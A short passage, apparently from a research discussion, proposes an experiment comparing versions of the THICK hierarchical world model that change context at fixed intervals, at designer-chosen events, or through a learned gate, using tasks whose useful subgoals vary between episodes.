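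Researchers are still developing such models, for instance in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), and the same experiment would work for them. One version of THICK could change its context at regular intervals, another at events chosen by a designer, and a third through its learned gate, with the same average number of changes in each. The tasks should include some in which the useful subgoals differ between episodes, because if finding a key always matters, a designer can choose that event in advance, and a network that discovers it has little chance to do better.
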